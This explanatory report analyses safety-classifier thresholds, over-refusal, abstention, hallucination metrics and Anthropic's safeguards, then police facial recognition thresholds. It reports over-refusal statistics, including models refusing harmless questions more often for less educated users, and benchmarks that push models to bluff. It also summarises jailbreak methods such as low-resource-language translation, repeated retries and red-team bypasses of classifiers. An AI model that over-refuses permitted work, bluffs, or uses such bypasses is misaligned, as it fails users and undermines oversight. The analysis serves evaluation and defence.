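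With a separate token for each category, operators can change one kind of refusal at a time. Jain and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 for two of the five categories. Refusals of unanswerable questions in one of them rose from 85.6% to 93.6%, while over-refusal rose only from 11.6% to 11.9% and F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946. But they chose 0.1 because it gave the best F1 on the same queries they used for the final test, so the gain is probably smaller on new queries.

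The token also made replies more consistent. When each query was tried five times, the model with the token gave five refusals or five answers for 87% of queries, compared with 81% without it. Inconsistency matters most for harmful requests, since a user can try again. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

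### Refusal that depends on who is asking

A cutoff inside the model can also shift with information about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, adding short invented biographies that differed in education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of the questions when there was no biography and about 11% when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker. The questions were harmless, so these were over-refusals.

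Translating a harmful prompt can make a model less likely to refuse it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful English prompts into languages that are rare in training data. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the prompts in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try each prompt in four such languages succeeded with 79% of them.

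Developers have since replaced both models, so the rates are out of date. The first study used only harmless prompts, so it cannot show whether a biography lowered the model's cutoff or made it worse at recognising harm. The same question remains open for languages in the second study, which used only harmful prompts. Testing both kinds of prompt with every biography and in every language would show which explanation is right.

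### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

A model that abstains when it is unsure can be measured by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. The model answers only when its confidence meets a threshold. Raising that threshold usually lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy, so abstention looks like a safe choice wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

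Raising the confidence threshold can increase average accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets, each with a misleading cue that usually goes with the right answer. They divided each dataset into groups by answer and cue, then raised the threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five. The last column shows how accuracy changed for the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

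| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
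| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, when the model answered only half the questions, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75%. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain the results using the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. At a threshold of 1, the model gives right answers where the margin is at least 1, gives wrong answers where it is −1 or below, and abstains in between. Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 but different means.

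| Group | Share of questions | Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| Second | 10% | 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| Third | 10% | −0.5 | 30.9% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| All | 100% | | 76.4% | 87.8% | 48.9% |

Abstention removes the answers with margins near zero, where right and wrong answers are about equally common. Most of the remaining answers are right in the first group but wrong in the third, where the model relied on the misleading cue and answered confidently. Jones and colleagues proved that when a group's margins follow a symmetric curve from a broad family that includes the normal curve, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and decreases it otherwise.

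The second group shows that abstention can help a group and still leave it further behind. To judge whether a group gets its share of the benefit, Jones and colleagues imagined a system that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the classifier at each threshold but abstains without regard to group. In the invented example, that system would be 77% accurate in the second group and 50% accurate in the third. The real classifiers fell well short of this standard for their worst groups.

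These gaps can matter a great deal in practice. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube. It does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube, many of whom are still untreated.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues retrained the classifiers with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error. Accuracy without abstention became much more similar across groups, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the classifiers abstained more. Small shortfalls against the imagined system remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method requires each example's group label during training, but not afterwards.

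All of these models were image and text classifiers from 2020 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps do not apply to today's chatbots. The mathematics still applies to any model that is confidently wrong about one group of questions. A tester can check for this by plotting selective accuracy against coverage for each group.

Even if selective accuracy were equal across groups, coverage would still differ. In the example, the model answers 52% of the first group's questions and 33% of the second's. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine what such differences could mean under British law, using hypothetical systems that advise officials and lenders. If a credit model has less data on a minority, using the same threshold for everyone withholds more of its predictions about that minority, so those applicants wait longer and depend more on the judgment of individual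 loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination. They think showing the uncertain prediction with a warning is easier to defend, because the official keeps the information, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions. It may not, because people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong.

### Scoring answers against a stated confidence target

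A model's willingness to abstain depends partly on how its developers score it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They argue that developers who optimise for such tests train their models to bluff.

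Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the question and score against it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above the target, t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to a target of two-thirds.

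Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The table shows how it would do if it followed each target.

| Target | Penalty | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 21.9% | 3.1% |
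| 0.9 | 9 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

The four rows describe one model with the same knowledge. If the test does not state the target, two equally capable models can get different scores because they guessed different targets. If the prompt states the target, one model can be the best at every target, and a tester can check whether its behaviour changes correctly with the target. Kalai and colleagues call this correct change in behaviour behavioural calibration. They want mainstream benchmarks to state the target, because a separate test for hallucination has little influence if all the well-known tests still reward guessing.

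The scheme works only if models can follow the target, and they may not do so reliably. In the instruction experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, how well Gemma 3 27B followed a stated threshold depended on the wording. Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches the model one cutoff that users cannot change afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method that varied the target in the prompt did not get the model to behave differently across targets, and proposes a new training method for the same purpose.

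Another approach trains the model to state its confidence and leaves the cutoff to the operator. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only right answers tends to damage calibration. Its method also penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. Models trained this way were better calibrated, but the operator still faces all the problems of choosing a threshold.

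### What a "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how much results depend on the measure. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) asked 6,000 short, difficult questions on 42 topics, without access to search. The prompt told models that they should answer only if they were confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong, but it did not state a target.

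The test's hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It therefore differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The hypothetical model in the last table would have a hallucination rate of 100% with a target of 0, 20% with a target of 0.5 and 4% with a target of 0.75.

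The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, or a target of 0.5. The table shows results for five models on the original version. The numbers of wrong answers were calculated from rounded figures. The results for the two Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

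| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 39% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 51% | 18 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39 of every 100 questions correctly, but Grok 4 gave 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 gave 49. A test that counted only correct answers would have ranked them equally, even though someone relying on GPT-5 would have received ten more false answers per 100 questions.

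For the two Kimi models, the hallucination rate is misleading. It rose from 39% to 51%, which Artificial Analysis describes as a regression. But the newer model gave only one or two more wrong answers per 100 questions and 13 more right ones. Counting only right and wrong answers, the share that were right rose from about 56% to 63%. The hallucination rate rose mainly because the newer model got more questions right, which left fewer questions in the denominator.

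The penalty also affects the ranking. Grok 4 beats Claude 4.1 Opus by three points with no penalty and loses by about five with a penalty of 1. They tie at a penalty of roughly 0.4, which corresponds to a target of 0.28. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and come fourth of the 36 models they tested. Net scores should therefore be reported with coverage.

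The current version of AA-Omniscience, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. It drops questions that had become too easy and uses a different grading model, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of around 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. It is small enough to run on a phone and presumably abstains on most questions.

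Which of these models is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. At a rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon can give at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions, a third as many as Fable. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Fable would score about −29, and Gemini would score higher even if it got only a fifth of the questions right. This rescoring is unfair to Fable, because nobody told it that the target was 0.9, and it might have abstained far more often if they had. A hallucination rate describes a model only at the cutoff it used under one prompt, so a high rate doesn't show whether the model is unable to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong or is just too willing to guess.

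Combining measures can create odd incentives, because a model's score can fall when it answers more questions correctly and makes no additional mistakes. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. For a model that gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong and abstains on 90, which is close to Fable's result, these two components contribute 10.04 points to the index. If the model learned the answers to ten of the questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 120 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and the contribution would fall to 10.00.

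## Testing again when the threshold, the classifier or the traffic changes

A filter's measured error rates go out of date when its operator moves the threshold or replaces the classifier, or when people start sending different requests. The table shows how much of an earlier test still applies after each kind of change if everything else stays the same. Changes in traffic take up three rows because harmful requests can become more common, their content can change, and the content of harmless requests can change.

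| What changes | What still holds | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | ROC curve, AUC | Both error rates, precision |
| Classifier | Test requests and their labels | Everything, after setting a new threshold |
| Base rate | Both error rates, AUC | Precision, calibration |
| Content of harmless requests | Recall | False positive rate, precision, AUC |
| Content of harmful requests | False positive rate | Recall, precision, AUC |

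A change of threshold is the easiest to test, because a tester who kept the scores of the test requests only has to recount how many reach the new threshold. But the old sample may be too small. With 1,000 harmless requests, the invented classifier flags about 23 at threshold 2 but only one or two at threshold 3, which is too few to measure a rate.

Results from red-teaming, in which people try to get past a filter, are harder to reuse at a new threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, so the old result holds as a minimum. If the operator raises it, the saved scores show which failed attacks would now succeed, but not what the attackers would have tried next after a success, so someone has to repeat the red-teaming.

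A new classifier scores requests differently, so the old threshold may produce different error rates. Suppose retraining raises every score in the invented classifier by 0.5. The AUC stays at 0.983, but a threshold of 2 now works like the old threshold of 1.5, and the false positive rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. Raising the threshold to 2.5 restores the old error rates. But two classifiers with the same recall can miss different requests. If both catch 84% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 13% of all harmful requests are ones that the old classifier caught and the new one misses.

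### Thresholds carried over to new traffic

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven filters to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each threshold was based on about 100 flagged WildChat messages, so chance could change the rate a little but not double it. The collections differ in several ways that could affect scores, including language (79% of the LMSYS messages were in English, compared with 46% in WildChat) and the use of markers in place of personal details, which appeared in 28% of the LMSYS messages.

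Bringing the rate on LMSYS back to 1% required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. These figures are what one would expect if the new harmless messages scored a little higher. In the invented classifier, adding between 0.27 and 0.53 to every harmless score produces almost the same numbers in both directions. Raising the threshold by the same amount would bring the share of harmless messages flagged back to 1%, but recall would fall from 75% to between 56% and 66% if harmful requests scored as before.

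New traffic can also cause errors that no threshold will fix. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of five open models, using openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. Each threshold was meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests. Schwarz then applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic, but one asked for help with something harmful, like spreading malware, and the other asked for help with legitimate work, like analysing malware after an attack. The table gives the range across the five models.

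| Test requests | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous | 0.996–0.999 | 94.4–97.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Pairs on the same topic | 0.701–0.860 | 94.3–100% | 68.6–98.6% |

Recall stayed close to its target, but the rule for setting the threshold did not limit false positives. Even with a new threshold chosen on the pairs, the average of the two error rates was between 22.9% and 32.9%, because the probes were now much worse at ranking requests. For the three models on which Schwarz tried it, training new classifiers on such pairs reduced the average error to between 3.6% and 11.4%.

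Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them. The pairs are deliberately hard, and ordinary traffic would contain far fewer close calls. The false positive rate was also at least 46.5% on three further sets, with 380 pairs in total, so the result does not depend on one unlucky sample.

An operator can detect a shift like the one Karne measured by tracking the share of requests flagged, without labelling much traffic. When harmful requests are rare, almost all flags are false positives, so this share is close to the false positive rate. For the invented classifier at threshold 2.33, with one harmful request in a thousand, it is 1.07%. If it rises to 2%, either harmless requests have started to score higher or harmful ones have become about 13 times as common. Reviewing a sample of the flagged requests would show which happened, because about 4% of them would be harmful in the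 first case and about half in the second. Misses are harder to monitor because nobody reviews most of what the filter lets through, so the operator needs fresh harmful examples to check recall.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The two best-known results for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers come from different systems, although the same January 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues reports both. According to the paper's abstract, an "early" system withstood over 3,000 hours of human red-teaming, and "enhanced" classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

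| Version | Harms covered | Main test of robustness | Refusals on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Human red-teamers, over 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version | The same | A sample of the red-teamers' prompts | About 1.74% of traffic |
| Chemical weapons version | Chemical weapons | Automated attacks | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

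The red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a subject. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom it estimates 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about weapons. No jailbreak in their 113 reports produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the researchers had put robustness first when they designed the prototype and set its thresholds. They considered it impractical to deploy because its refusal rate was 44%.

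To reduce false positives, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted topics used to generate training data, retrained the classifiers and reset the thresholds. They also switched to a smaller underlying model. The red-teaming result therefore doesn't apply to either later version. In the researchers' tests on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the improved version let through fewer attacks than the prototype. But the red-teamers had written those prompts to get past the prototype, and nobody had yet had a chance to look for weaknesses in the improved version. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

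*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of four more systems at Anthropic. One was a rebuilt version of the original design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers. The "exchange" system judged each answer together with the request. The two-stage system used a classifier that needs little compute to decide which exchanges a better one should check. The final system also had two stages, but its first stage was an activation probe. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

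| System | Production traffic refused | Red-teaming queries | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rebuilt original shows that the 2025 red-teaming result is weak evidence of how a usable system would perform. With its thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, red-teamers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions. The prototype, which had the same basic design, resisted every such attack but refused 44% of traffic. The underlying models, training data and questions also differed, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference.

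The final system's refusal rate and red-teaming result do appear to describe the same system, and the paper presents them that way. The system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refused 0.05% of queries in a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which it judged real traffic without affecting what users saw. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack and no universal jailbreak. However, the paper does not give the thresholds or confirm that they were the same in both tests. An appendix also describes the refusal rates as coming from the first week after deployment, rather than from a month-long trial.

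One successful attack is too little evidence to rank the final system above the others. Red-teamers would find at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries about half the time if the final system were as vulnerable as the exchange system, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the rebuilt original. Results also depend on who attacks. The bounty programme found no attack on the two-stage system that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks.

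Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. That comparison mixes several changes. The older figure is an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using classifiers for chemical weapons alone. The newer figure is the share of all queries to a later model, including harmful ones, that were refused, and it covers more kinds of weapon. The final system refused about a third less than the rebuilt original, but more than either of the intermediate systems. Much of the 87% may therefore come from where Anthropic set the thresholds and how it measured refusals, and less from the new design.

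### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in the months after its release, and published different evidence each time. At launch on June 9, 2026, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly.

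Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the approach for cybersecurity. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which in the terms used here means a lower threshold.

A wider margin also changes how serious a successful jailbreak is, because some of the requests that get through will be ones the company blocked only as a precaution. It also makes the false positive rate depend more on which requests testers count as harmless. Anthropic's guide to the cyber safeguards has a category called "low-risk dual use", which includes finding software flaws that other models can already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as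 part of the margin. A tester who counts them as harmless will report a higher false positive rate than one who leaves them out.

Part of the launch evidence on misses comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports that the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes of ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. That is a miss rate of 0.7%. The 95% upper confidence bound would be about 1.9% if the episodes were independent, but they were not, because the model made ten attempts at each of only 41 flaws. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so an episode could count as caught after the model had already done a good deal of work. The test also did not involve a person trying to get past the classifiers.

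Anthropic reported that bug bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of deliberate attacks, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Users complained immediately, some of them about another safeguard, which covered work on building frontier AI models and at first made answers worse without telling the user. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that does this "categorically misaligned". Outsiders also can't measure false positives when interventions are hidden, because a user can't tell a blocked request from a poor answer. Anthropic soon replaced the hidden change with a visible fallback. The article still described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave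 the question "What is protein?" as an example. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. It also quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who said the model outperformed almost every other public model he had used.

On June 12, the US government put export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass its cyber safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often. It also argued that the technique had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked.

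The 99% is recall on a single technique that the developers knew about when they trained the classifier, so it is little evidence of recall on other attacks. Whether the earlier bug bounty result still applies depends on how Anthropic installed the new classifier. If Anthropic added it to the existing classifiers and the system blocks whatever any of them flags, everything blocked before is still blocked, but if it replaced one of them, some old attacks could succeed again. The announcement does not make clear which Anthropic did. Anthropic said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but gave no error rates from those tests.

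On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. At launch, the company had blocked almost all biology queries rather than delay the release by weeks or months for a more precise classifier. For the update, it rewrote the rules on what to block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. The classifier still flagged requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Flagged requests now went to Claude Opus 5.

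The announcement gives no miss rate before or after the update. Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. An 85% cut in fallbacks can come with a much higher miss rate or with almost no change in it. At threshold 1, the invented classifier flags 15.9% of harmless requests and misses 2.3% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 1.98 cuts false positives by 85%, to 2.4%, but raises the miss rate to 15.4%. If retraining also raises the mean score of harmful requests from 3 to 4, the same threshold of 1.98 still cuts false positives by 85%, but the classifier misses only 2.2% of harmful requests.

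Anthropic's description of the retraining suggests that the classifier improved, and a diagram in the announcement shows the boundary moving so that more harmless requests pass. Both could have happened at once. The drop in fallbacks is good evidence that the model became more useful for biology, but it can't show whether more harmful requests now get through. To find out, a tester would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, each at its own threshold, and then have red-teamers attack the new one. Any refusal rate for biology or medicine measured before August 7 comes from a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced.

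A later version, Fable 5.1, was better at cyber tasks, and Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for it. According to its system card, the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Fable 5's launch came before the July classifier, which increased false positives in coding, so a programmer who had been using the July version would need a separate comparison to know how much had changed.

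## Judging whether the choice of threshold shaped a published result

The two invented classifiers in the first section have the same AUC, but the first catches more harmful requests at a low false positive rate and the second catches more at a high one. A company selling either one could publish a true figure showing that its product is better. To tell whether a publisher has done this, a reader needs evidence about how it chose the threshold. The table lists four kinds, from weakest to strongest.

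| Evidence | What it shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher does not name the threshold | It could have picked a favourable one | Secrecy, carelessness, or a threshold fixed long before the test |
| The result reverses at another threshold that people might use | The conclusion depends on the choice | A good reason for the threshold, or no knowledge of the other result |
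| Someone changed the threshold after seeing results | The results could have influenced the choice | A fault that the results exposed |
| Published results differ systematically from all the results obtained | Selection distorted the published record | A habit of reporting the best cutoff, with no intent to mislead |

None of the four proves dishonesty. That takes evidence of motive, such as internal documents, which outsiders rarely see.

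### The British police threshold

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the algorithm used to search custody photographs was biased. It was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the person in the police's image was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. After about a month, the police went back to the lower threshold.

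Wilding and Boffey, writing for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, quote documents in which the council accepted that the change reduced bias by race, age and gender, but recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces had complained that a once-effective tactic now returned "results of limited benefit".

Out of every 100 searches, 42 that used to return at least one face now returned none. Nobody can tell from those figures whether the police lost good leads or bad ones. If only 14 of the 100 people were in the database and the algorithm still found them all, all 42 lost results were false matches. If 56 were in the database and the algorithm had found them all at the old threshold, the police lost 42 correct identifications. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut correct matches only from 99.0% to 91.9%, but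 those photographs were mostly sharp. Correct matches for blurred security-camera images would tend to score lower, so more of them would fall below the threshold. To settle the question, forces would have to count how many of the faces returned at each threshold were later confirmed by investigators.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office, which provides the system, replied that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

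The police could have upgraded the software instead of accepting the bias or losing leads. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the database ran version 5.5 of an algorithm that had reached version 5.9. The algorithm's maker says the upgrades improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. The maker is describing its own product, but the police could have tested the claim.

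The documents are unusually strong evidence about the threshold in use, because they show that the police went back to a threshold they already knew was more biased, and did so to get more leads. They do not show that anyone distorted the laboratory's results, and the laboratory's published report includes the thresholds where the algorithm did badly. How those results were described to the public is a separate question.

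### What ministers, the regulator and the public were told

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares its first findings with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and then raise the threshold |
| October 2024 | Ministers first learn of the bias; the police lower the threshold again around this time |
| April 2025 | The Home Office receives the final report |
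| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| December 4, 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |
| The following week | Wilding and Boffey reveal that the police had raised and lowered the threshold |

The dates for the Home Office and its ministers come from a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026, in *Police*). A colleague's answer (Hanson, 2025, in *Biometrics*) gives a less exact date for the first findings, between March and October 2024.

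Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated December 5, that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Hanson later told Parliament that the Home Office had briefed the regulator before publication. Both accounts can be true, but the briefing came about 20 months after the Home Office first saw the findings and only days before they were published.

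The government's *Summary* gives results "at the operational setting used by police" but doesn't specify the setting. According to the *Summary*, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting if that person was in the database. It was also more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". When Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold the police were using, the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say.

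In the laboratory's test, the algorithm found the right person in 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. If the government's "over 99%" came from the same test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% at 0.8 and 71.6% at 0.7, far above the rate for white women at both thresholds. "A limited set of circumstances" understates either result, and a reader who does not know the threshold cannot tell which one applies.

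Ministers' answers to Parliament also left out the most relevant fact, that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias and then lowered it again. Jones (2025), in *Police*, lists how the government and police had responded to the findings: a review of training and guidance, an inspection, and the purchase of a replacement algorithm. That answer doesn't mention the threshold changes, and neither does Hanson's or Jones's of January 2026. Hanson did say that independent testing helps to ensure that algorithms run at settings where significant bias is negligible, but the police had tried a less biased setting with this algorithm and abandoned it.

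Officials dropped the limits on the claim about the replacement algorithm as they repeated it. The *Summary* states that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Jones and Hanson wrote in their December 2025 answers that it "can be used with no statistically significant bias". The Home Office spokesperson quoted by Wilding and Boffey said that it "has no statistically significant bias". This last version covers the algorithm at any threshold, which is much more than a test at a few settings can support.

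### The inspectorate's report

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine these searches. In March, Jones (2026) wrote in *Police* that the inspectors would look at whether there had been, or were likely to have been, wrongful arrests. They reported in November. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, they found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some officers "placed excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough checks, and that police did not always record their use of the technology.

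These findings weaken the police's defence, which depends on officers checking each match. Missing records also make the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because nobody can trace how an unrecorded search led the police to a suspect.

According to CaraComp, police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The total is close to the 25,000 searches a month that the government gives for the national database, so the two figures probably cover much the same activity. The return rate was 56% before the threshold rose in 2024 and 14% afterwards. At 74%, the police were almost certainly not using the higher threshold that year, although the images they searched with may also have changed.

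The government announced plans for a new law on the use of facial recognition in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4. It intends to create an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### Verdicts that change at a nearby threshold

A small change in threshold reversed a finding about an earlier police facial recognition algorithm. Chris Philp, a former policing minister, told MPs that the National Physical Laboratory had "tested definitively" the software that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces used to scan crowds. He said the forces could achieve equitable results by setting the threshold to 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. But the same test found more false positives at 0.58 and 0.56, and a statistically significant imbalance between groups, according to Biometric Update's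 *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

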